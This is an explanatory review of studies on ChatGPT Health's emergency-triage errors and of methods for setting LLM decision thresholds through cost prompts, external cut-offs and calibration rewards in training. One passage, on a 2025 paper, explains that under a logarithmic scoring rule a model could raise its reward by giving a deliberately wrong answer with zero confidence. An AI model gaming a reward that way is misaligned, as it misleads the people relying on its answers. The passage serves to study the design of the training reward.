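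### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The best-known dispute about a default trade-off concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added data such as vital signs and lab results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, for a total of 960 prompts. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms.

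ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians decided which was right, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring levels. These are the results for the other half:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
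| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The news reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that its advice was not urgent enough. That is 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of just four vignettes about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The rates for the four vignettes were 94%, 81%, 31% and 0%. Because these rates vary so much, four other vignettes could plausibly have given an average of 20% or 80%.

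After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct, though OpenAI may have updated it by then. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that it had trouble with complicated cases that had an "element of time".

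The written explanations fit that description. ChatGPT Health treated several asthma patients' ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised them to see a doctor within two days. It often identified ketoacidosis by name but still misjudged the urgency and gave the same advice.

The study's other widely quoted result is that remarks from friends or relatives shifted the advice, with an odds ratio of 11.7. This applies only to vignettes with two acceptable levels, where the advice differed from the baseline in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Those counts give a simple odds ratio of about 4.5. The published 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care, so the remarks made the advice less stable but not clearly less urgent. In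 vignettes with a single right answer, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage.

### Why the false alarm rate is both 10% and 65%

Yamin and colleagues put ChatGPT Health's false alarm rate at about 10%, while Ramaswamy and colleagues, using the same responses, reported that it over-triaged 65% of the people who should have stayed at home.

The 65% is 83 of the 128 responses to people who needed no care, and it counts any advice to see a doctor, even in a few weeks. The 10% counts only advice to go to the emergency room, out of all 512 responses where that was unnecessary. At least 50 of those 512 responses (9.8%) gave this advice to people who needed a doctor within days or weeks. These account for nearly all of the 10%, so hardly any of the people who needed no care can have been told to go to the emergency room. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical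 emergencies* (2026) wrongly reported that 64.8% of "safe individuals" were told to seek immediate care.

A scale with four levels has three thresholds, and a system can be more cautious at one than at another. ChatGPT Health had a low threshold for recommending a doctor's appointment but a higher one for recommending the emergency room. A single cost ratio can describe only one of these thresholds.

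### The case for a reluctance to refer

Yamin and colleagues argue that much of the under-triage came from an implicit preference against sending people to hospital. That version of ChatGPT Health was no longer available to test, so they tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered it.

All of these models ranked the cases well, giving the emergency the higher probability in at least 95% of pairs of one emergency and one other case, but they differed in how readily they recommended the emergency room. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates between 12% and 28%. If 50 of 1,000 patients had an emergency, those rates would lead to between 114 and 266 unnecessary visits. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies. Stating the error costs in the prompt changed the advice most of the models gave, as the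 next section describes.

The results for psychiatric cases are similar. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the 15 chatbots together under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and that 763 of their 786 errors rated a case as too urgent. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. ChatGPT Health's tendency to avoid recommending the emergency room was unusual by comparison.

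Yamin and colleagues note that they could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, whose instructions and safeguards OpenAI has not disclosed. They also note that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would catch at the same false alarm rate, so a threshold can't explain the whole failure.

The second caveat is serious. Changing the threshold moves a system along its trade-off curve but can't push it below the curve. Suppose a model ranks 95% of pairs correctly and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for emergencies and one for other cases. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it should catch about 85% of emergencies. A threshold strict enough to catch only 48% would produce false alarms in fewer than 1% of other cases. ChatGPT Health missed emergencies at the rate expected with a very strict threshold, but its false alarm rate was what a much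 looser threshold would produce.

The default ratios recovered for 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, including three for GPT-5-mini, all moderately to strongly favored avoiding missed emergencies over avoiding unnecessary referrals. If GPT-5-mini still misses emergencies, its stated probabilities are probably too low, which can happen even when it ranks cases well. If ChatGPT Health had a stricter threshold than GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's hidden instructions or the test format may be why. Yamin and colleagues didn't have ChatGPT Health's own probabilities, so they inferred its preference from another model's curve.

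The evidence on ranking is also more limited than the number of prompts suggests. The main analysis used 576 prompts, but these were variants of 36 vignettes, only four of which were emergencies. In a larger analysis, Yamin and colleagues also counted as emergencies the cases where physicians would accept either the emergency room or a doctor within 24–48 hours. The share of correctly ranked pairs then fell to between 88% and 94% for the models with high reasoning.

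### The case that the test format was responsible

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to test how much this mattered, and the main result reversed between the two studies.

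The first study tested five models on 17 original scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% when the models answered ordinary patient messages in free text. The difference was much larger for three of the models on one asthma case. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in 25 of 25 runs when they could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

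The second study used the original 60 vignettes and six models and varied the patient's wording and the answer format separately. An independent physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency.

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Advice in the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
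| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text did slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation improves the models' performance. They offer several reasons for the reversal. The first study used different cases, left measurements out of some patient messages, and changed the hidden instructions and the answer format at the same time. In both studies, other language models had to translate free-text answers into one of the four levels, and the second study showed how much could get lost in that step.

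Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage received the label "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". The advice was usually to see someone today, and to go to the emergency room if a blood test was high or the symptoms got worse, but the scale has no level for "today". When two language models scored the same six free-text answers about ketoacidosis, one recorded an emergency referral in one answer and the other in five, so the scoring alone can produce a large difference.

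Free text doesn't always cause this problem. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots caught 94% of emergencies when they chose a letter and 96% when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation. The free-text prompt asked how soon the person should get medical help, which probably left less to interpret.

The format can't explain the 52% on its own, because other systems did much better with the same prompts. The six models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies, all of them in the asthma vignette without test results. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the full set of 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and, like ChatGPT Health, over-triaged about two-thirds of the people who should have stayed at home.

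The comparison with the six models is less direct because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the plainest of the 16 variants of each vignette. On those variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one out of four emergencies, and its overall accuracy was 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%. The extra details in the other variants can greatly change a model's recommendations. On the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 variants that had no remark from friends or relatives, but in only 1 of the 8 that included one.

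The right answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the patient had to go to the emergency room immediately. If either of the two most urgent levels were acceptable for asthma, only the ketoacidosis vignettes would count, and ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall from 52% to 16%. But this was one physician's view, and three physicians had set the original labels using clinical guidelines.

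### Looking inside smaller models

If the format changes the answer, it could do so while the model reads the case or while it chooses what to say. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated which it was in three small open models, using the same 60 vignettes. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the case was an emergency.

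While the models were reading the case, the classifiers ranked at least 95% of pairs correctly in both formats. Just before the models began to answer, the figure fell to about 87% for Gemma 3 4B, 80% to 84% for Gemma 3 12B and 50%, no better than guessing, for Qwen3-8B. The study concludes that the format probably acts when the model selects its answer.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The instruction to choose a letter came after the case, and these models process text from left to right, so the format could hardly have affected their activity while they read the case. The later drop was also about as large in free text as in multiple choice, so it can't explain why the two formats gave different answers. When the researchers altered some of the internal activity linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

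Gemma 3 4B scored 55% when it answered with letters and 72% in free text, while Gemma 3 12B scored 82% with letters and 72% in free text. The smaller model's low score with letters was largely due to how the options were matched to the letters, since its accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice. A team that sees a model lean toward one level of urgency should try shuffling the letters before concluding that the model treats one error as worse than another.

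### Replies from OpenAI and the original authors

Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reported that a spokesperson told CNBC the product is meant for conversations in which people can ask follow-up questions and add details.

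The second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues gives this some support. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. But the patient couldn't reply in any of these studies, so they don't show whether a conversation would have led to the right advice.

Ramaswamy and colleagues answered similar criticism from a referee before publication. They chose the letter format because it gave reproducible results and left less room for interpretation, and they had not tried other prompts. They also argued that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly, so real performance was unlikely to be better than in the test. The later results support this argument only in part, since patient-style wording lowered accuracy with free-text answers but raised it with letters. Neither they nor OpenAI appears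 to have published a reply to the two reanalyses.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, and each covers part of the evidence.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A high threshold for the emergency room | Recognizing ketoacidosis but advising a wait; large differences between models that rank cases well | Too many false alarms for such a strict threshold |
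| The format of the test | Under-triage between 17% and 50% for the same six models | Why OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies with the same prompts |
| A disputed label for asthma | 28 of the 33 misses | The five ketoacidosis misses |
| Risk estimates that are too low | Missed emergencies despite good ranking | Whether ChatGPT Health's estimates were in fact too low |

To separate them, someone would need to test one system in several ways on the same patients. The test should include at least 100 different emergencies, since more variants of the same four would add little. Several physicians should label each case independently, using a scale that includes "see someone today". For each patient, the tester would use a new session for each question, asking for the probability of an emergency, a yes/no decision in each of the two wordings, a letter, and a free-text answer that says how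 soon to get help.

Suppose the system misses a patient who needs the emergency room. If it estimates that patient's risk at 3%, it has misjudged the case. If it estimates the risk at 60% and advises against the emergency room in every format, its threshold is too high. If it estimates the risk at 60% and recommends the emergency room in free text but not when it has to choose a letter, the format caused the error. Physicians should also read the free-text answers to check whether the advice was wrong or was only scored as wrong.

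To test OpenAI's objection, the tester could also write the patient's replies in advance, such as a blood sugar reading or whether the inhaler helped, and give them only if the system asks. The tester could then count how many of the cautious first answers lead to the right final advice.

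## Telling a model the costs or setting the threshold outside it

A team that dislikes a model's default trade-off can change it without retraining the model. It can state the cost of each error in the prompt and have the model answer yes or no, or it can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare that with a cut-off. Both methods mainly change which errors the system makes and don't teach the model to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

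### Stating the costs in the prompt

At a cost ratio of 10, a prompt for emergency triage might read:

> Should this patient go to the emergency room now? Sending home a patient who needs emergency care costs 10. Sending in a patient who doesn't need it costs 1. Estimate the chance that the patient needs emergency care, then choose the option with the lower expected cost.

The team could also do the arithmetic itself and write, "Answer yes if the chance is at least 9%."

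Yamin and colleagues tried both versions in their triage study, with similar results. They gave 18 combinations of model and reasoning level seven cost ratios, from 1:100 (an unnecessary referral is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency) to 100:1 (the reverse). They then inferred the ratio from each model's decisions, as they had for the defaults.

| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
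| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models, without reasoning | Barely moved, and kept favoring referral |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at all reasoning levels | Moved in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes |

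Adjusting the threshold too little can matter a lot at high cost ratios. A model told to use a ratio of 100:1 should refer anyone with at least a 1% risk. If it acts as though the ratio were 20:1, its threshold is 4.8%, and it doesn't refer a patient with a 3% risk.

Stating cost ratios of 5 and 10 raised the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold normally increases both. Stating the costs may also have made the model's decisions fit its own probabilities better. But the test had only four emergency vignettes, so a change on one or two of them could produce the whole gain. On a broader set of emergencies, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

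As with the default ratios, these results show only how well the decisions fit the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

An earlier experiment was less successful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four diagnostic tasks in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Telling the models the costs usually shifted their decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's decisions shifted the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

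Measuring the ratio a model uses is more reliable than asking the model for it. In that experiment, the ratios that models reported correctly predicted between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while the ratios recovered from their behavior predicted between 61% and 82%.

### The mirror test

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker responses in four older models. Each model read 768 women's medical records, which included age, blood glucose and body mass index, and classified each woman's risk of developing diabetes as "HIGH" or "LOW". The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three phrasings. The original phrasing gave the cost of a false negative as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. In variant A, missing a patient was N times "as costly" as flagging a healthy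 one, and in variant B, a missed diagnosis was N-fold "more serious" than an unnecessary alert.

The mirror test checks whether a model applies the cost ratio to the correct error. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push answers toward "HIGH", and the same increase in the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed case should push them toward "LOW". If a model reacts only to the larger number, its answers will shift the same way both times. A model passed if its answers shifted in the right direction for most patients in both comparisons.

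The table shows five of the 12 pairs of model and phrasing. The figures are average changes in the log-odds of "HIGH", where +0.7 roughly doubles the odds and −0.7 roughly halves them.

| Model and phrasing | Missed cases become costlier (should rise) | False alarms become costlier (should fall) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Pass |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Pass |
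| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 70B, variant B | −0.14 | −0.22 | Fail |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, variant B | −1.45 | +0.08 | Fail |

Only two of the 12 pairs passed, and both are shown here. Qwen 2.5 7B moved toward "HIGH" by the same amount whichever error became more serious. Qwen 2.5 32B passed with the original phrasing but moved in the wrong direction with variant B. When a missed diagnosis became more serious, it moved toward "LOW" for all but two of the 768 patients.

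The count depends partly on which ratios are compared. When the ratios were 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, Llama 3.1 70B passed with all three phrasings, though one pass was very narrow. Passing also shows only that the change was in the right direction, not that it was the right size.

The failures weren't due to missing information. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These ranked the women by diabetes risk about as well as standard statistical methods, with an area under the curve of 0.81 to 0.83. They could also tell which error the prompt described as costlier. That was easy in the early layers, where the different wording was enough to give it away, but it remained possible at the depth where the decision was forming. The models therefore had both pieces of information and mostly failed to combine them correctly. (The study didn't alter the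 internal activity, so it can't show exactly where the process failed.)

Without any stated costs, all four models leaned heavily toward "HIGH":

| Model | Future diabetes cases missed | Women without later diabetes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 53% |

### Why the two studies disagree

Reasoning probably explains much of the difference. The models in the diabetes study had to answer with one word, and none was a reasoning model. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also barely responded to the stated costs when they couldn't reason. Capability seems to help too, since GPT-5.4 needed little reasoning and only the two larger models ever passed the mirror test.

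The prompts also set different tasks. The triage prompt included the cost of each error and an instruction to choose an action that minimized the expected cost. The diabetes prompt also included the costs, but the task was to classify a patient's risk, which sounds like a question about belief. That could justify ignoring the costs, but not moving in the wrong direction.

The main uncertainty about the triage results is how much they depend on phrasing. Yamin and colleagues tested one way of stating costs and one way of stating a threshold, so their success may not carry over to a hospital's own wording. They describe their prompts as ordinary language, but the published template lists numerical costs and describes the model as trained in decision analysis. A nurse's instruction to "please be careful not to miss anything" is much vaguer.

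A team that plans to use cost prompts can run the mirror test itself. With 100 borderline cases, four ratios (1:20, 1:2, 2:1 and 20:1) and three phrasings, the test takes 1,200 calls to the model. Borderline cases are best because the stated costs are unlikely to change an answer the model is already certain of. If the model returns only "yes" or "no", the team can compare the share of "yes" answers at each ratio.

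### Setting the cut-off outside the model

Some models barely respond to stated penalties even when they can reason. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

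Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the models, skipping any question on which the model's stated confidence was too low. On the hardest exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's normalized score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by skipping the entire exam. The rule was correct, but it led to poor decisions because the models overstated their confidence.

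It is therefore safer to choose the cut-off by testing it on cases with known answers. The procedure is as follows.

1. Ask for the probability in a separate session, without mentioning costs or actions. In tests of small models, Yamin and colleagues found that a prompt asking for a short, direct answer with the payoffs included shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance variation would explain. They used the average of five answers as the model's underlying estimate, which also reduces random variation.

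2. Keep the question and the way the software reads the answer fixed. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked for the probability that a label was correct and the probability that it was not. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum missed 100% by 12 points on average when the model wrote out its probabilities, and by 29 points when software calculated them from how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities, missed by 6 points. A cut-off chosen for one question or readout may be wrong for another.

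3. Collect cases from the place where the system will work, and have experts label them without seeing the model's probabilities.

4. Calculate the total cost of the errors at each possible cut-off and choose the lowest.

5. Check the chosen cut-off on different cases. The winning cut-off will usually look a little better on the cases used to choose it than it really is.

Here is an invented example for a hospital with 1,000 reviewed cases, 50 of them emergencies, and a cost ratio of 10.

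| Refer if the stated probability is at least | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 240 | 250 |
| 3% | 4 | 100 | 140 |
| 9% | 15 | 40 | 190 |
| 20% | 25 | 15 | 265 |

The formula gives a threshold of 9%, but a threshold of 3% does better because this model's probabilities are too low. The model gave 71 patients a probability between 3% and 9%, and 11 of them (15%) had an emergency. Their true risk was above 9%, so the hospital should refer them.

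This is why the method can work even when the model is poorly calibrated. If the model halved all its probabilities, the best cut-off would also halve and the hospital would refer the same patients. The model only has to rank the patients well and give different probabilities to patients with different risks. If it gives half of them a probability of 5%, no cut-off can separate the patients in that group.

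The cut-off can fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the hospital starts using the system in a walk-in clinic where only 10 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. The model gives emergencies and other cases the same ranges of probabilities as before. The 3% cut-off now costs about 112 units, mostly from false alarms, while the 20% cut-off costs about 66. Patients the model puts between 3% and 9% now have a true risk of only about 3%, so referring them is no longer worthwhile.

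A worse problem arises if the model ranks a new type of patient badly, because no cut-off will fix that. The hospital should recheck the cut-off on fresh cases regularly and whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the population it serves.

### Capping the share of dangerous cases among those cleared

Some organizations find it easier to set an error limit than a cost ratio. For example, they might require that at most 5% of the cases a system clears are dangerous. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested ways of meeting such a limit in content moderation, AI safety checks and document filtering. No person was available to review uncertain cases, so the system had to block uncertain messages and keep uncertain documents. In document filtering, the "dangerous" error was discarding something relevant.

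They used a statistical method called Learn Then Test. The team fixes a list of cut-offs before looking at the reviewed cases, and tests them in order from the strictest to the most permissive. For each one, it counts the cases that the system would clear, $N$, and the dangerous ones among them, $K$. It then calculates how likely it would be to see $K$ or fewer dangerous cases if the true share were exactly at the limit, $\alpha$:

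$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{K} \binom{N}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

If that probability is 10% or less, the cut-off passes and the team tests the next one. The team stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive cut-off that passed. The method has at most a 10% chance of choosing a cut-off whose true share of dangerous cases is above the limit.

Messoudi and Mansar compared it with two simpler rules, using limits from 5% to 50%.

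| How the cut-off was chosen | Settings where the share exceeded the limit | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Set it equal to the limit | 42% | 7.1 points |
| Use the most permissive one that met the limit on reviewed cases | 52% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test | 8% | 0.1 points |

Setting the cut-off equal to the limit works only if the probabilities are accurate. In one moderation test with a 15% limit, 61% of the messages cleared by a model called Span-01 were harmful. The rule based on reviewed cases often gives a cut-off that only just meets the limit, so the next set of cases can easily exceed the limit by chance.

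Learn Then Test is safer partly because it often finds no acceptable cut-off, and the system must then treat every case as dangerous. This happened in 129 of 282 settings, and at a 5% limit the method found a cut-off in only 10 of 47. Even when none of the cleared cases are dangerous, passing the test requires at least 22 cleared cases at a 10% limit, 45 at a 5% limit and, by the same formula, 230 at a 1% limit. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the reviewed ones, so it fails when the case mix shifts.

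A limit on the average risk can still allow bad decisions about individual cases. Suppose 900 patients each have a 1% risk and 100 each have a 30% risk. If the system clears all 1,000, it will wrongly clear about 39 of them (3.9%), which meets a 5% limit. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should refer every patient whose risk is above 5%, which includes the 100 high-risk patients. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, clearing those 100 would cause about 570 units, compared with 70 for referring them.

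A limit also does nothing if it is higher than the base rate. When only 3% of patients are ill, a system that clears everybody meets a 5% limit. So it makes more sense to choose the cut-off from the costs and use the limit as an extra check.

### Which method to use

An outside threshold is usually the better choice when software makes the same yes/no decision many times and the team has reviewed cases. It applies the same rule to every case, an auditor can see the rule, and the team can change the trade-off without rerunning the model. If the costs differ from case to case, as with card payments of different sizes, one threshold isn't enough. The team then has to use the reviewed cases to correct the model's probabilities, so that the software can calculate a threshold for each payment.

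Cost prompts suit conversations where the user knows the stakes, the possible actions vary and nobody has a set of reviewed cases. They work best when the model is capable and can reason, and when the prompt names both errors and their costs and asks what to do instead of how high the risk is. The exact wording should pass the mirror test before the prompt is used.

Yamin and colleagues suggest combining the methods by finding the best cut-off on local cases and then stating the equivalent ratio in the prompt. For the hospital in the example, a 3% cut-off corresponds to a ratio of about 32, even though the hospital considers a miss only 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The larger number compensates for this model's low probabilities, so it could be badly wrong for another model.

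It can be risky to give a model a probability and then ask it to decide. In the four diagnostic tasks, this made models more decisive and changed the cost ratios implied by their decisions. If the software has already applied a threshold, it is safer to have the model explain the decision than decide again.

### When the user has stated no costs

Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for the user's priorities or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. That default is reasonable in emergency triage, where a missed emergency can kill someone. It is harder to apply to benefit fraud, where a false alarm may be the worse error. An organization screening for fraud has to decide whose safety comes first before it sets the default.

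The software should check that both costs are present instead of relying on the model to detect a missing cost. When Yamin and colleagues asked small models for short, direct answers about which cost information was missing, if any, the models were right on only 11% to 43% of items. Both costs were present in half of the items, so always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%.

Sometimes the system doesn't need the exact ratio. For a patient with a 20% risk, the best action changes at a cost ratio of 4, so the system could display, "Go to the emergency room if you think missing an emergency would be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary visit." Most people would probably say it is. At a 2% risk, the change comes at a ratio of 49, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a missed emergency is that much worse, so the system should prompt the patient for their view.

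## Training a model to act on stated costs

Training can build one trade-off between false positives and false negatives into the model, improve the probabilities it states, or teach it to follow whatever costs a user gives. Stating costs in a prompt or applying a threshold to the model's output doesn't change the model itself.

### What a reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model has to say whether an X-ray shows a fracture. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a false alarm and −9 for a missed fracture. If the probability of a fracture is $p$, the average scores are

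$$\text{"yes"}: \; p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p \qquad\qquad \text{"no"}: \; (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-9) = 1-10p$$

"Yes" scores higher when $p > 1-10p$, which simplifies to $p > 1/11$, so the best policy is to answer "yes" whenever the risk exceeds about 9%.

This reward sets a cost ratio of 10, not 9. The right answer scores 10 points more than the wrong one when there is a fracture, and 1 point more when there is none. A penalty of 8 would give a ratio of 9.

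The threshold also depends on the mix of cases in the training data. Suppose a team trains on equal numbers of broken and healthy bones, but only 5% of its patients have a fracture. The odds of a fracture are then 19 times as high in training as in the clinic, so the model learns to treat a patient with a real risk of 0.5% as if the risk were 9%. It will answer "yes" in almost every case where there is slight doubt. The team can avoid this by training on a realistic mix or by dividing the cost ratio in the reward by 19.

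Even with the right mix, a model trained with this reward learns only one trade-off. If the hospital later decides that a missed fracture is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, it has to train the model again. The doctor also can't tell from a "yes" whether the risk is 10% or 90%.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

The alternative is to have the model state a probability $q$ and score that. The Brier score charges $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if there is a fracture and 0 if there isn't. The average charge is

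$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. For a patient with a 20% risk, stating 20% costs 0.16 on average, stating 10% costs 0.17 and stating 0% costs 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true probability always gets the best average score.

Some sensible-looking rules aren't proper. If the charge were the distance between $q$ and the outcome, stating this patient's actual risk of 20% would incur an average charge of 0.32, while stating 0% would incur 0.20. The model would learn to round every risk below one half down to zero.

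An accurate probability serves every user, because each can apply a different threshold to it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalized this link between probabilities and thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They took a reward for answering or declining at one threshold and averaged it over all thresholds with equal weight, which produced a Brier-type score.

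The Brier score gives equal weight to errors of the same size at any probability, which is a drawback when the danger is rare. Stating 1% when the risk is 3% adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty, the same as stating 50% when the risk is 52%. Under NICE's 3% threshold for urgent referral, only the first error would cause a patient to miss a referral. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes the first error about 16 times as heavily as the second.

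A team can also choose the weights. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that any non-negative weighting of thresholds (within mild mathematical limits) gives a reward that a model can't increase by misstating its confidence. A hospital could therefore put most of the weight on thresholds between 1% and 10%. It should leave some weight everywhere else, because a model loses no reward by confusing 20% with 60% if no threshold between them has any weight.

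### How well calibration rewards work

The best-known test of this idea is *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows. The paper's method, RLCR, also makes the model state its confidence and subtracts the Brier score of that confidence from the reward.

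The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. After RLCR, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% after ordinary training). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before any training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 after RLCR. This is a large improvement, but a model that is off by 21 points is still too inaccurate to use with a 3% threshold. A hospital would need to train the model on cases like its own or correct the probabilities afterward.

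Damani and colleagues also prove that a model never gains from a deliberately wrong answer under the Brier score, but can under the logarithmic score. Suppose a model's best guess at a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, that guess earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a diagnosis that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0. The logarithmic score is safe for yes/no questions such as "Is there a fracture?", because a model that is unsure about "yes" is just as unsure about "no" and so has no answer it knows is wrong.

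Others have had less success with rewards like RLCR's. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that in the longest run on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, average confidence stayed at 91% to 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were lightly tuned, so they show only that such rewards don't automatically produce good calibration.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that one possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces. If the model always gives a confidence of about 90%, it never produces a "30%" for training to reinforce. Before training, a team can sample a few hundred answers and check whether low probabilities ever appear.

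### Teaching small models to use the stated costs

Training can also target the decision directly. In the study with the student who may drop out, Yamin and colleagues trained six small open models this way, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. An organization might need such models if its data can't leave its own computers.

They took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, in fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and wrote each case as a short description. They combined every case with each of five pairs of costs, which set the threshold at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. They worded each combination in eight ways, none of which stated the threshold. Some wordings described a protective step such as insurance, some a bet or a trade, some a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one, and some just gave the relative costs.

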